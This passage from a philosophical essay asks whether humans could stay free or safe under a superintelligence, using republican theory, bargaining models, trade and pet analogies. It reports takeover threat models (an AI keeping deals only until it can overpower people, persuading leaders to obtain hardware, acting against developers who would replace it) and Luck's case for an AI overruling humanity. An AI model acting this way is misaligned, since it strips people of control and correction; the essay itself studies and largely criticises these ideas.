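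Luck also points to a passage where Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain a republic without domination. Luck thinks this may show that Pettit's own intuitions run counter to Sparrow's, but he accepts that the line may be only rhetoric. It probably is, since Pettit is asking whether ordinary people could ever live up to his recommendations, not proposing that anyone hand power to a machine.

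Luck's use of psychology is more concerning. He cites research in which people who thought about AI in relation to God became more positive about it, and he says he hopes to draw on this. Comparing a powerful AI to God might make it seem more acceptable without giving people a good reason to accept it.

The case that God would leave people free is also stronger on one point than Luck allows. A perfectly good God cannot want to do wrong, and Sparrow grants that an AI unable to want to harm people would leave them free. Luck could reply that Sparrow's exception is for an AI that cannot act against human interests, and a good God might act against them for someone else's sake. That reply seems correct, but it means that even a perfectly good being might not always take humanity's side.

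The parallel is weakest for an AI whose goodness nobody can verify. On Swinburne's account, God is good as a matter of logic, so a person who wishes for that God doesn't risk getting a bad one. Developers can't make an AI good by defining it as good. They would have to judge its motives from its behaviour and whatever they could learn about its workings, and a hostile machine that expected to gain power would have a reason to behave well until then. Building an AI also has consequences that wanting God to exist does not. At most, the parallel shows that a perfectly good master might be welcome, not that people should risk trying to build one.

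### Two futures and "optimal freedom"

Luck's positive case rests on two imagined futures that begin the same way. People use a friendly superintelligence to develop technologies that transform humanity, and they become extremely decadent despite the AI's efforts. They fear losing their endless luxury, so they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one.

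In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops humanity from doing this. Luck judges the second future better all things considered, although it frustrates what humanity wants at the time. He concludes that people should hope for an AI that never acts against their interests for the wrong reasons, rather than one that never acts against them at all.

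Such an AI would leave people what he calls optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as possible while still allowing the AI to step in when this was right. He thinks it should prevent only some wrongs. It should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child a little too harshly, because that would take too much freedom from the parent.

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and denies that domination is always bad. He doesn't dispute the first four steps above but rejects the fifth, because he thinks people should want to be optimally free rather than completely free.

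Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pet, as long as they see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. He still thinks losing their freedom would be a serious loss, even if they were right to accept it. Luck disagrees. He says that a friendly superintelligence might be very bad for other reasons, but that the loss of freedom would not make it bad if the superintelligence were the right kind of agent. He is not particularly confident that it would be.

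Luck's two futures don't fully support this conclusion. Republicans object to uncontrolled power, not to all interference. Police officers who stop a lynching interfere with the mob, but they dominate nobody if courts and voters control them. Luck's story seems to require uncontrolled power only because all of humanity is the mob, which leaves no decent person to control the AI. Even then, the AI might not need to be a master. If the attack depended on its help, it could refuse to design the weapons, just as an engineer can resign without gaining power over her employer.

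Luck also assumes that the AI judges correctly when to intervene. The story includes the risk that humanity would attempt something monstrous, but not the risk that an AI with the power to overrule humanity would do so by mistake. In practice, designers would have to compare the two. The story does show that freedom from domination isn't the only thing worth having, but most republicans would already agree with that.

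### Parents who justifiably dominate

Luck supports his view with the more ordinary example of raising children. Gheaus (2021), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, argues that some domination of children by the adults who raise them is justified, because the children would lose too much if all of it were removed.

To decide whether an adult is dominated, many republicans ask whether the adult controls the power others have over them. Young children don't yet have the authority to control such power, so Gheaus asks instead whether it is bound to serve their interests. On her account, a parent dominates a child if the parent can set back the child's interests and get away with it.

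Some of this power has to remain. Parents make many decisions a day, often too quickly to weigh every interest. They also usually arrange their own lives and their children's together, so a family that shares meals and outings will sometimes do what the parent enjoys, even when something else would be better for the child. Constant monitoring could prevent abuses, but it would destroy the intimacy that children need. Gheaus concludes that children have an interest in being raised by people with some dominating power over them, but not in those people using it. She still calls this domination regrettable. Luck, by contrast, thinks people should object only to being wrongly dominated.

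The rest of Gheaus's paper helps him even less. She thinks parents today have far more power than children's interests can justify, including the power to refuse a beneficial vaccination or circumcise a child for cultural reasons. She objects most strongly to parents' monopoly on care. They can dismiss a nanny the child loves, forbid a friendship or move away, and the child may have no other adult to turn to. Gheaus would let parents exclude other carers only for the child's own sake. She suggests compulsory early day care and a secular form of godparenting for every child. A child with several independent carers could contest her parents' decisions.

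Gheaus also rejects the political theorist John Ferejohn's suggestion that we rely on parents' virtue to protect children. She argues that republicans don't normally accept voluntary restraint as a safeguard, and that the evidence on abuse and neglect shows how often it fails.

Both points count against Luck. A single superintelligence with the final say over human affairs would have the sort of monopoly that Gheaus wants to end. Luck requires it to be the right kind of agent, which is an appeal to its virtue. He quotes Gheaus's demand for the least dominating arrangement possible, but he doesn't work out what this would require of an AI. By her reasoning, it would probably require several independent protectors, none of which could exclude the others.

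Luck says he isn't comparing adults with children. He uses the example of parents only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and Gheaus's account does support that. But her reasons apply to children in particular. A child can't yet manage her own life, and she needs a close relationship with the people who manage it for her. They must also let her make more of her own choices as she matures. Adults under a superintelligence could already manage their own lives, and they might never outgrow its control. It is also far from clear that they need a close relationship with an AI, and Gheaus says that children need affectionate human beings "rather than robots".

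### Whether anyone could be free by Pettit's standard

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) argues that people are already unfree by the standard Sparrow uses. If Simpson is right, Sparrow's argument is much less worrying. He reasons that the state dominates everyone unless the people are strong enough to control it, but that people with that much strength dominate one another. Kolodny also raises the worry about a people this strong.

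Simpson develops the point with a slave who has three masters. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can together. Suppose one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse to help. Either of those two could change his mind, so each of them dominates the slave. Now suppose all three are kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because he would still have reason to ingratiate himself with them and nothing protects him except their good will.

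He gives a more realistic case from rural India. People have lynched Dalits, members of the castes once called untouchable, for drawing water from a well that higher castes also used. Suppose that everyone in one village has come to reject caste, and a Dalit man now pumps water there without fear. Only the villagers' beliefs have changed, and Pettit does not count people's moral beliefs as a check on their power. On Pettit's account, the Dalit man would therefore still be unfree, and so would everyone else, even in a society of morally perfect people.

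Pettit might say that a group doesn't have a power that none of its members has. Simpson answers with the example of holidaymakers who link arms to save a drowning swimmer. Before they form the chain, none of them can reach the swimmer alone, but as a group they can already save him. Likewise, no one can make a revolution alone. Pettit needs people to have this kind of joint power over the state, so he can't deny that they also have it over individuals.

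Lovett and Pettit reply, as Pettit does about hostile crowds, that a group dominates only when its members are ready to act together. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her together, though neither could alone. Even if two of them want to, they can't act as a team until each knows what the other wants and they have a shared plan, such as a place to meet. Lovett and Pettit call a group that meets these conditions a capable team. Sounding out a neighbour about an assault is also risky in a healthy society.

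By the same conditions, citizens can be a team capable of resisting a government that breaks the constitution without being one capable of attacking a random individual. The norms that support a protest would probably turn people against anyone who proposed such an attack. Lovett and Pettit admit that citizens may lose their power over the government if it intimidates them or they stop caring about politics.

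The reply is convincing for large numbers of strangers but less so for the three masters, who could easily agree on a plan. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may have good reason to fear the masters and defer to them before they become a capable team. They attribute this to the probability that the masters will become one, not to existing domination. So a person can have good reason to flatter others who don't yet dominate him. This weakens one of Sparrow's supporting arguments, since he treats a life of anxiously trying to please an AI as a sure sign of domination.

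The reply gives little reassurance about a superintelligence, however, because a superintelligence would be a single agent with no need to find accomplices or arrange a meeting place. Citizens could know one another's minds, have an excellent plan and still be too weak to resist it. Lovett and Pettit also agree with Simpson that, on the republican view, virtuous self-restraint doesn't remove domination. If Lovett and Pettit are right, Pettit's theory withstands Simpson's criticism, and Sparrow can still use it.

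If Simpson is right instead, a friendly AI might leave people free. He concludes that a person's freedom always depends partly on other people's civic virtue, and that people with enough inner restraint do not threaten it. He isn't writing about superintelligence, but his reasoning could also apply to an AI with a reliably good character. This would be a bigger concession to friendly AI than Luck makes, because people would still be free.

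There are two reasons to be cautious about applying Simpson's view in this way. First, the virtue he has in mind belongs to many people, so others can step in if one goes bad, whereas nobody could step in against a superintelligence. Second, domination comes in degrees, which depend on how many choices it affects, how much those choices matter and how easily the powerful party could interfere. Even if everyone is already somewhat unfree, an AI that could immediately interfere with almost anything would make people much less free than neighbours who would first have to conspire.

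Simpson discusses a case from the philosopher Matthew Kramer that is close to a friendly superintelligence. A giant has overwhelming power over everyone near him but spends his days gathering food and meditating. Kramer says that the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free. Simpson says the example doesn't show that republican freedom is impossible, because people could still have it where no such giants existed, or where the state could protect them from giants, as in Lilliput. No such giant exists now, but a superintelligence that no state could restrain would have the same kind of power.

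The table shows which step of Sparrow's argument each critic denies, or would deny if the critic's general view applied to AI.

| Critic | Step denied | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Trust and Cooperation* | 1, that a superintelligence could interfere at will | Great intelligence does not by itself bring great power |
| Simpson | 4, that domination makes people unfree | Freedom always depends partly on the virtue of others |
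| Kramer | 4 | A gentle giant has power over his neighbours but leaves them free |
| Kolodny | 4 | What people object to is standing below someone in a hierarchy, not domination |
| Luck | 5, that people should want complete freedom and so should not build the AI | People should want only as much freedom as leaves room for rightful interference |
| Gheaus | 5, but only for children | Some domination is regrettable but necessary for good care |

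## Testing whether bargaining or trade could protect the weaker side

Self-interest, as well as kindness, can restrain a powerful party. A landlord who dislikes his tenants may still mend the roof, because he wants the rent and they could move out. If people had something a superintelligence wanted, or could make enough trouble for it, they might be fairly safe even if it didn't care about them. They would also be better off with a friendly one, since they wouldn't have to rely entirely on its character. Butler's machine-minders had this kind of protection as long as the machines needed fuel and repairs.

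### Whether justice depends on strength

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures who live among people but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make people feel the effects of their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would require nothing, and the creatures could own nothing against their masters' wishes: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." He adds that people plainly stand in this relation to animals. If a superintelligence stood in the same relation to people, they would keep their homes only as long as it let them.

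Hume reasons that justice exists because it is useful. People are only moderately generous and goods are moderately scarce, so rules about property and promises leave everyone better off. These rules can stop being useful when conditions change. After a shipwreck, for example, nobody asks who owned the plank that keeps them afloat. The rules are also of no use to a party so strong that breaking them never harms it.

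People would still want a contract with Luck's friendly superintelligence, but on Hume's account it would have no need to sign one. Two of Hume's other examples describe conditions that would make justice unnecessary. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother with property, and if everyone cared as much about others as about themselves, nobody would ask for a contract. A friendly AI might come close to providing both conditions. But abundance makes property pointless only when nobody wants more than there is, and an AI whose projects could always use more energy would keep energy scarce. Luck's AI also has some goals that people may not share, so it falls short of Hume's perfect benevolence.

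His historical examples suggest that the promise of gentle usage may offer little protection. He says that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to imagine themselves in this position, and that they then abandoned both justice and humanity. He is more hopeful about women, who in many countries could own nothing. Men acting together were strong enough to keep it that way, but he says women could usually charm some men into siding with them. Humans could not divide a single AI in this way.

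Thomas Hobbes had explained a century earlier why people seldom face such a gap among themselves. In *Leviathan* (1651), he points out that the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. His *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen* turns this into a definition: "They are equals, who can do equal things one against the other." By that definition, people could not be equals with an AI that ran in hundreds of data centres and that no assassin could reach.

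Hobbes thought that rough equality gives each party a reason to strike first, because each can destroy the other, and that only a common power they both fear can make them safe. He also thought that promises bind people only through fear of the consequences of breaking them. A superintelligence with no power above it would have no such fear, so humans would have to rely on its good will to keep a treaty.

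The philosopher Martha Nussbaum rejects the link between justice and strength. Nussbaum (2005) finds this link in John Rawls's theory of justice, which pictures a social contract between parties roughly equal in power and resources. Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, argues that this picture fails people with severe mental disabilities. A society that fully includes them cannot be doing so for economic gain. In her view, people have a claim to support because of the dignity of human need, whether or not they have anything to bargain with.

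Nussbaum cites a change in American schooling as evidence that people can act on such claims. In 1972 a federal court ruled that the public schools of Washington, D.C., could not deny children with mental disabilities a suitable education, and that a shortage of money must not affect them more than other children. Congress turned the decision into national law three years later. The children could not have retaliated against anyone, and Nussbaum concludes that people sometimes pursue justice for its own sake. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she extends her approach to other animals.

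Nussbaum is convincing about what the strong owe the weak, but Hume's pessimism about whether the weak will get it is harder to dismiss. The children had powerful outsiders on their side, as do the adults whom inspectors protect from their carers, but people under a superintelligence might have none. Nussbaum's argument gives a well-disposed AI a good reason to treat people justly, but it doesn't give people a way to make an indifferent AI do so.

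### What people would get from a bargain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational parties would divide a gain that neither could get without the other's agreement. His solution depends on each side's disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal. The parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over their disagreement points. If every unit is worth the same to whoever receives it, each side gets its disagreement point plus half the surplus, which is the total minus both disagreement points.

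The table applies this to 100 units that people and an AI have to share.

| Situation | AI alone | People alone | Surplus | AI's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each can secure 30 without a deal | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| The AI can secure 95 and people nothing | 95 | 0 | 5 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| The AI can take everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| As in the second row, but people can spoil 20 of the AI's 95 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 87.5 | 12.5 |

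The formula always splits the surplus evenly, so the unequal shares come entirely from what each side could do alone. Skilled negotiation could not protect the people in the second row, because their cooperation adds only 5 units and they get half of that.

How bad a 2.5% share would be depends on how much there is to divide. The world economy now produces roughly $14,000 a year per person, and 2.5% of that is about $350, less than a dollar a day. But 2.5% of what a superintelligence might produce from the whole solar system could make everyone rich. People could therefore do very well materially from a bargain in which they had almost no bargaining power.

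The last row quantifies Hume's point about resentment. People gain nothing directly from spoiling the AI's work, but the ability to do so raises their share from 2.5 to 12.5. Workers use the same kind of power when they strike. This protection is risky, though, because the AI would gain by removing people's ability to do damage before they used it, which is the danger Hobbes saw between rivals.

The disagreement points can also change after the parties make a deal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider an AI that wants to preserve itself and is useful to people but not yet able to overpower them. Both sides could gain from an agreement, but the researchers expect it to last only until the AI can take over. In the table, the parties would move from the first row to the second or third.

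They argue that agreements between human groups generally hold because neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Two nuclear powers keep the peace as long as an attack would destroy the attacker too. If one could destroy the other with near certainty, the main reason for peace would be gone. They observe that large gaps in power between human groups have usually turned out badly for the weaker group. They also think an AI that expected its developers to replace it might act against people without being sure of success, rather than wait for a stronger position.

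This argument concerns an AI that puts its own survival first. A friendly AI might keep a bargain it could easily break, but the bargain would then get humans only what the AI was already willing to give.

For now, people have a strong fallback if bargaining fails. Bengio and colleagues note that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, a rogue AI would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware. This dependence may protect people less than it seems to, because a very persuasive AI could get what it needed by winning over a few leaders of a government or company. An agreement made while people were strong would protect them later only if it gave them something the AI could not take back.

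### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Trade seems to offer people protection without any threats. Whichever party gives up less of other goods to make something has a comparative advantage in it, even if the other party makes everything faster. Suppose a person can make either 1 X or 1 Y in an hour, while a machine can make either 1,000 X or 100 Y. The machine is far better at both, but it gives up 10 X for each Y and the person gives up only 1 X, so the person has the comparative advantage in Y.

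Any price between 1 and 10 X for each Y benefits both sides. At a price of 5, the person spends an hour making 1 Y and sells it for 5 X, five times as many as she could have made herself in that hour. The machine makes those 5 X in 18 seconds, while making the Y would have taken it 36. Both sides would still gain if the machine became a thousand times faster at both tasks. People who expect humans to keep their jobs alongside a superintelligence often have this result in mind.

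The calculation leaves out the food, land and energy the person needs to stay alive, some of which the machine could use. Suppose the resources that sustain her for an hour could instead run the machine for a fiftieth of an hour, long enough to make 2 Y. If the AI leaves her those resources, she makes only 1 Y, and the AI has to pay her for it. An AI that could take the resources would gain more by doing so than by trading.

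An AI that respected property could produce much the same outcome by buying the resources people need. It could make 20 X with the resources that support the person for an hour, so they are worth 20 X to it. She can never earn more than 10 X for an hour's work, so the AI would outbid her for them. She could still live well if she owned a farm and rented it out, but then her property rights would protect her, not her skill at making Y. Hume thought the strong had no reason to respect such rights.

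Something similar has already happened to horses. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Railways had already taken over long-distance haulage, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled carts and carriages over short distances. Engines small enough for cars, lorries and tractors could do that work too, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses remained in work. In the United States, the number of horses and mules on farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Clark says that all the horses could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered the cost of their feed.

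Full employment today does not guarantee that workers will stay in demand as machines improve. England had more working horses in 1901 than at the start of the Industrial Revolution, so demand for them had grown over a century of better machines. That demand fell when engines could do most of the remaining jobs.

Unlike people, horses couldn't own property or vote, and their owners decided how many of them to breed. People who lost their jobs to AI could live on income from property or on tax-funded support if they still controlled the law. The history of horses is therefore good evidence that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to people who kept political power.

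### A model in which the AI can steal

The economist Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about self-interest. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something else, such as more paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can buy or steal it. He weakens people's position in stages and argues that even such an AI would often hold back.

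At first, people have a government that can punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing power. The AI will trade rather than steal as long as the threat is credible, meaning that punishing a theft must leave people better off than tolerating it. Thompson accepts that people would leave some minor thefts unpunished, as societies tolerate some crime. A patient AI could exploit this by making each theft slightly too small to be worth punishing.

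He then supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that other AIs of equal strength control other areas and people can move between them. If the local AI steals everything, people leave and take their zinc production with them. It can avoid this by skimming, which means taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets in the period when it steals everything, s what it gets in each period after that, and T what it gets in each period from skimming. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places now on a unit that it will receive next period. Skimming is at least as good for the AI as stealing if

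δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the discounted value of the output the AI would lose by stealing, and the right side is the extra it would get immediately. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, then δ must be at least two-thirds. A less patient AI, with a lower δ, would take everything. Rival AIs would help people only if the AIs competed for them, and Thompson acknowledges that the AIs might collude.

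If they do collude, or if a single AI is far stronger than the rest, people have nowhere to go. Thompson thinks the AI would then tax them. The same inequality applies, because people who have lost everything have little incentive to keep making zinc. He follows the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has a stake in his subjects' prosperity. Thompson says an AI with no natural lifespan would probably be patient, so it would rule as a "rational autocrat". It might even commit to a fixed tax schedule to encourage production. He warns that building AIs that care only about the near future, as some safety researchers suggest, could backfire by making them steal.

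Life under this autocrat could still be grim. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, and thinks a patient AI would give them food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract from them over time. By the same reasoning, it would have no motive to look after anyone too old or ill to work. The arrangement would also fail the test of fair exchange, because people could not refuse the AI's terms.

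In the last stage, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in future output. People can respond by making only enough zinc for their own use. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, so it has to pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. The AI pays if it is patient enough to prefer a later delivery of zinc to ignoring people. Thompson says people are worse off here than under the autocrat, but his own ranking of the payoffs suggests they are better off if the AI is patient, because they get the full benefit of trade, whereas the autocrat taxes them and gives nothing back.

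Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is impatient. His conclusion depends on the AI wanting what people produce, an assumption he defends in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. He says a superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc, but its computing power would be more valuable for interstellar engineering or designing tiny machines. The footnote leaves out the resources needed for people's upkeep and the possibility that the AI could build simple machines to do the dull work.

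The result changes if the AI can replace the miners. Suppose it can seize the mine, run it with its own machines and get 60 units in every later period, instead of the 10 that demoralised people would leave it. Taxing people still brings in only 40. The inequality now requires δ to be at least 1.5, which is impossible, so even a perfectly patient AI would steal. Patience protects people in Thompson's model only because stealing reduces the AI's later income. Payment in advance has the same weakness, because an AI that can't take zinc before it is made can still take the mine.

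Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to rob them, but it might badly harm them as a side effect, for example by polluting the air. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more eager they would be to pay. But a truly self-sufficient AI would want nothing they had. He closes with Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. The butcher's self-interest led him to treat customers well because they could pay him, but it gave no such protection to the cattle he slaughtered.

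### Partnerships between species

Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species mutualism. People shelter the bacteria in their guts, which help them digest food. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves roam close to their young, and the wolves leave the young alone. Zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away and that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Mutualism can survive a very large gap in power. Humans could probably wipe out bees, but they have good reason to protect them because bees pollinate crops.

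Some writers conclude that a superintelligence might value people in the same way, or keep them in case they became useful later. They also point out that species which don't cooperate often avoid or ignore each other. Swimmers keep away from jellyfish, and most people never think about plankton. In their view, greater capability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so capability alone is no reason to expect an AI to destroy them.

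Greater capability also makes partners easier to replace, an effect missing from this argument. People protect bees because pollinating crops by other means would be expensive. If a cheap machine pollinated crops better, farmers would lose their main reason to care about bees. A superintelligence would be unusually good at inventing such replacements, so the gap in capability would weaken its partnership with humans even if it had no hostile intentions.

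Counting peaceful relationships between species is also a misleading way to estimate people's chances, because most of those species don't compete with each other. Bengio and colleagues think an invasive species is a better comparison, because developers design AI to do the work that people do. When an invader has a large advantage, the native species usually ends up in a smaller role, if it survives. They add that human activity is now causing a mass extinction that nobody intended, so a species isn't safe just because people ignore it. Plankton, for example, can be affected by what people put in the sea.

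A predator that would starve without prey has a reason to spare some of it, but only while it has nothing else to eat. The example therefore doesn't show that the strong must always spare some of the weak. Dogs and cats, also common examples of partners in exchange, are a harder case because many owners keep them without needing any work from them.

### Whether people would be cheap to keep

An AI with no use for people might still spare them because it would give up so little by doing so. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that could gather energy and materials throughout the solar system could leave people all the sunlight they have now and lose a negligible fraction of its resources.

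Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, replied to this in a 2024 essay called *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He pointed out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, would be roughly $77. Arnault could easily give a stranger that amount, but that doesn't mean he will. An AI likewise needs a reason to leave the sunlight alone. If its goals always benefit from a little more energy, it has a small reason to take the sunlight and no reason to leave it.

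The reply works well against the claim that an AI would spare people simply because doing so takes few resources. It works less well if the AI cares about people even slightly. Arnault probably would pay $77 to save someone drowning in front of him. When protecting people takes so little, even a very weak preference for human survival could be enough, so people might survive under an AI that was far from friendly in any ordinary sense. But they would be depending on that preference, and so on charity, as Hume's weak creatures do.

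Sunlight may also be only a small part of what a superintelligence would give up by sparing people. It would start out on Earth and would want mines, factories and power stations there long before it could use the rest of the solar system. People left entirely alone might build another AI to challenge it. The AI could prevent this by sparing people but controlling what they built, and it might give up much less that way than by letting them govern themselves. Similarly, a pet's food is usually a small part of its owner's budget, but the owner still controls the pet. The fact that people need few resources to live is therefore a better argument that they would survive than that they would be free.

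Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that a superintelligence might treat people well for a more self-interested reason, in the hope that a still more powerful AI would later treat it well. Van Belle has high confidence in this principle but says there is no empirical evidence for any of the principles he proposes. The hope seems unlikely to be fulfilled, because the later AI would gain nothing by rewarding kindness to people unless someone had designed it to do so. If the first AI was the designer, it could make its successor kind to AIs like itself and leave people out.

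He also thinks a superintelligence might preserve people as insurance, because it might be unable to reproduce some human experiences or qualities without a biological body. This would give it a reason to keep some people, perhaps in varied conditions. But it would not need all eight billion, just as seed banks need only small samples to protect crops.

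## Testing the comparison with pets and other domestic animals

Millions of people feed dogs and cats that do no work for them. Bargaining and trade don't explain this, since a lapdog has nothing to trade and couldn't do its owner much harm. If affection alone can keep a weaker party safe and fed, people might not need strength or usefulness to live well under a superintelligence. How reassuring this is depends on why owners care for pets and whether an AI would have any similar reason.

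An argument from analogy takes a familiar case and predicts that a less familiar one will resemble it in some further way. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha says that a good analogy needs a clear link, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the predicted one. The new case must also lack any difference that would break the link. The number of resemblances matters little. If a drug poisons rats by blocking an enzyme that people also have, it will probably poison people. A difference between the rat and human enzymes would matter a great deal to this prediction, but the fact that rats have tails does not.

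Writers use the comparison with pets to predict several things, and each prediction depends on a different fact about dogs. Dogs are powerless because their owners control their food, movements and breeding. They are comfortable because their owners are fond of them. They look unlike wolves because breeders selected for traits they liked over many generations. A superintelligence could have an owner's control without the fondness, so people might be as powerless as pets without being as comfortable.

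### Most animals under human power are not pets

Judged by numbers alone, dogs have done very well from living with people. The world has an estimated 700 million to a billion dogs, but only about 200,000 to 250,000 grey wolves remain, which is at least 2,800 dogs for every wolf.

Most of these dogs, however, perhaps three-quarters, roam freely instead of living like pets. They choose their own mates and live mainly on rubbish and handouts, but they can live only where people tolerate them, and they have no say in where that is. In August 2025, after reports of bites and rabies, India's Supreme Court ordered officials to round up Delhi's stray dogs and keep them in shelters. Dog lovers protested, and eleven days later the court changed its order so that most of the dogs would return to their streets once vets had neutered and vaccinated them.

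Total weight gives a better idea than head counts of how people use the animals in their power. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) that the world's domestic mammals weigh about 630 million tonnes, including about 420 million tonnes of cattle, 20 million of dogs and 2 million of cats. Wild land mammals weigh about as much in total as dogs. The group's later paper, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), estimates that in 1850 wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domestic mammals combined. Since then, the total for humans and their domestic mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, and the wild total has fallen by more than half.

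Dogs and cats, including strays, make up about a thirtieth of domestic mammals by weight. People kill more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. A pig can learn much of what a dog can, but few pigs are kept as pets. Which species people cherish has depended more on history and taste than on their abilities.

Anyone who predicts that people would be an AI's pets therefore assumes that people would join a favoured minority. Wozniak's optimism depends on this assumption. Fortune (2015) reported that he had once found the idea of machines in charge frightening but now found it comforting, because he expected them to know that "they have to keep nature, and humans are part of nature". People also know that they have to keep nature, yet the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half since 1850.

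These figures don't give the odds of each outcome for people. Farm animals are numerous because people eat them, and a superintelligence would have no use for meat. Lindsey Soffes, writing for the American advocacy group Rise for Animals in *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, warns of "human farming", in which AI would treat people as commodities and labour, breeding and slaughtering them. That seems unlikely, because an AI that could build better machines wouldn't need human labour. It is easier to imagine people sharing the fate of wild animals, which have mostly lost their habitat to people who wanted the land and bore them no ill will.

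### How closely people control the animals they love

Domestication is the change in a population over generations as another species controls its breeding and living conditions. Humans have a lot of this control over pets. American owners have had roughly four in five of their dogs neutered. Norwegian law allows neutering only for good reason, so most dogs there can still breed. This difference comes from human customs rather than the dogs' preferences.

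People also control whether an unwanted pet lives. The ASPCA, an American animal-welfare charity, estimates that shelters in the United States killed about 607,000 dogs and cats in 2024, down from about 2.6 million in 2011. This is a great improvement, but the animals had to rely on people to make it.

Breeding has also done harm that nobody intended. *The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health in dog breeds* (Bannasch and colleagues, 2021) found that inbreeding averaged about 25% across 227 breeds, the level expected in the offspring of a brother and sister. Bulldogs have such large heads that vets delivered 86% of their litters by caesarean in a British survey by Evans and Adams (2010). But in the Dog Aging Project, a large American survey, owners reported most common ailments about as often in mixed-breed dogs as in pedigree dogs. The breeders of the worst-affected breeds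 were usually fond of their dogs, but they bred them for a look they liked, and the damage built up over generations.

### Comparing a dog's position with a person's

The table compares a pet dog with people living under a superintelligence that already controls what they depend on.

| Feature | Pet dog | People under a superintelligence | How well the cases match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | The owner buys it and decides how much to give | The AI runs the farms, power stations and transport | Closely, unless people keep a supply of their own |
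| Movement | The owner uses leads, fences and doors | The AI could close roads and borders, but might never do so | Closely in power, perhaps not in daily life |
| Reproduction | The owner picks a mate or has the dog neutered | People choose their own partners, but the AI could limit births or alter genes | Loosely at first |
| Leaving | A dog that runs away can live as a stray | There may be nowhere beyond the AI's reach | People may be worse off |
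| Objecting | The dog can growl, hide or refuse | People can argue, petition and propose alternatives | People are better off |
| Organising | Dogs can't plan a joint refusal | People can, unless the AI stops them | People are better off |
| Reason for care | Affection, company, habit and sometimes work | Whatever motives the AI's training produced | Unknown |

The rows on food, movement and leaving support the prediction that people would be powerless, but only if we assume the AI is in control. The comparison can't show that an AI would ever gain that control.

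The prediction of comfort depends on the last row. Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023) treats dogs, half in jest, as a superintelligence that manipulates people. Dogs evolved alongside humans and made humans fond of them, and owners now buy them toys, clothes and advanced surgery. But dogs have lived with people for at least 14,000 years, and people already had an instinct to look after helpless young. An AI would start with no such instinct, and people could not realistically wait that long for it to grow fond of them.

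*But why would the AI kill us?* points out that the horses still around after losing their economic use are kept because some people like them. For people to be safe in the same way, an AI would have to like having them around more than it liked anything it could build from the same matter. Dog owners don't face that choice, because they can't turn a dog into something they would like better.

### Speech, design and human writing

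People differ from dogs in ways that could help people under a superintelligence. Some differences might reduce the AI's power over them, while others might only make the AI more inclined to use that power well.

Speech can reduce the gap in power while people still have some power of their own. They can warn one another, vote, strike and write down what they were promised. Once an AI no longer needed their cooperation, speech could work only by persuading it. The Cherokee had most of the advantages that speech and writing can bring. By 1828 they had a constitution and a newspaper printed partly in their own script, and in 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. In 1838 the army drove most of them west anyway, and thousands died. In 2021 an Oklahoma court found that the reservation a treaty had promised them still existed. Their written claim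 had survived the defeat, but it helped them only when a court had the will and the power to enforce it.

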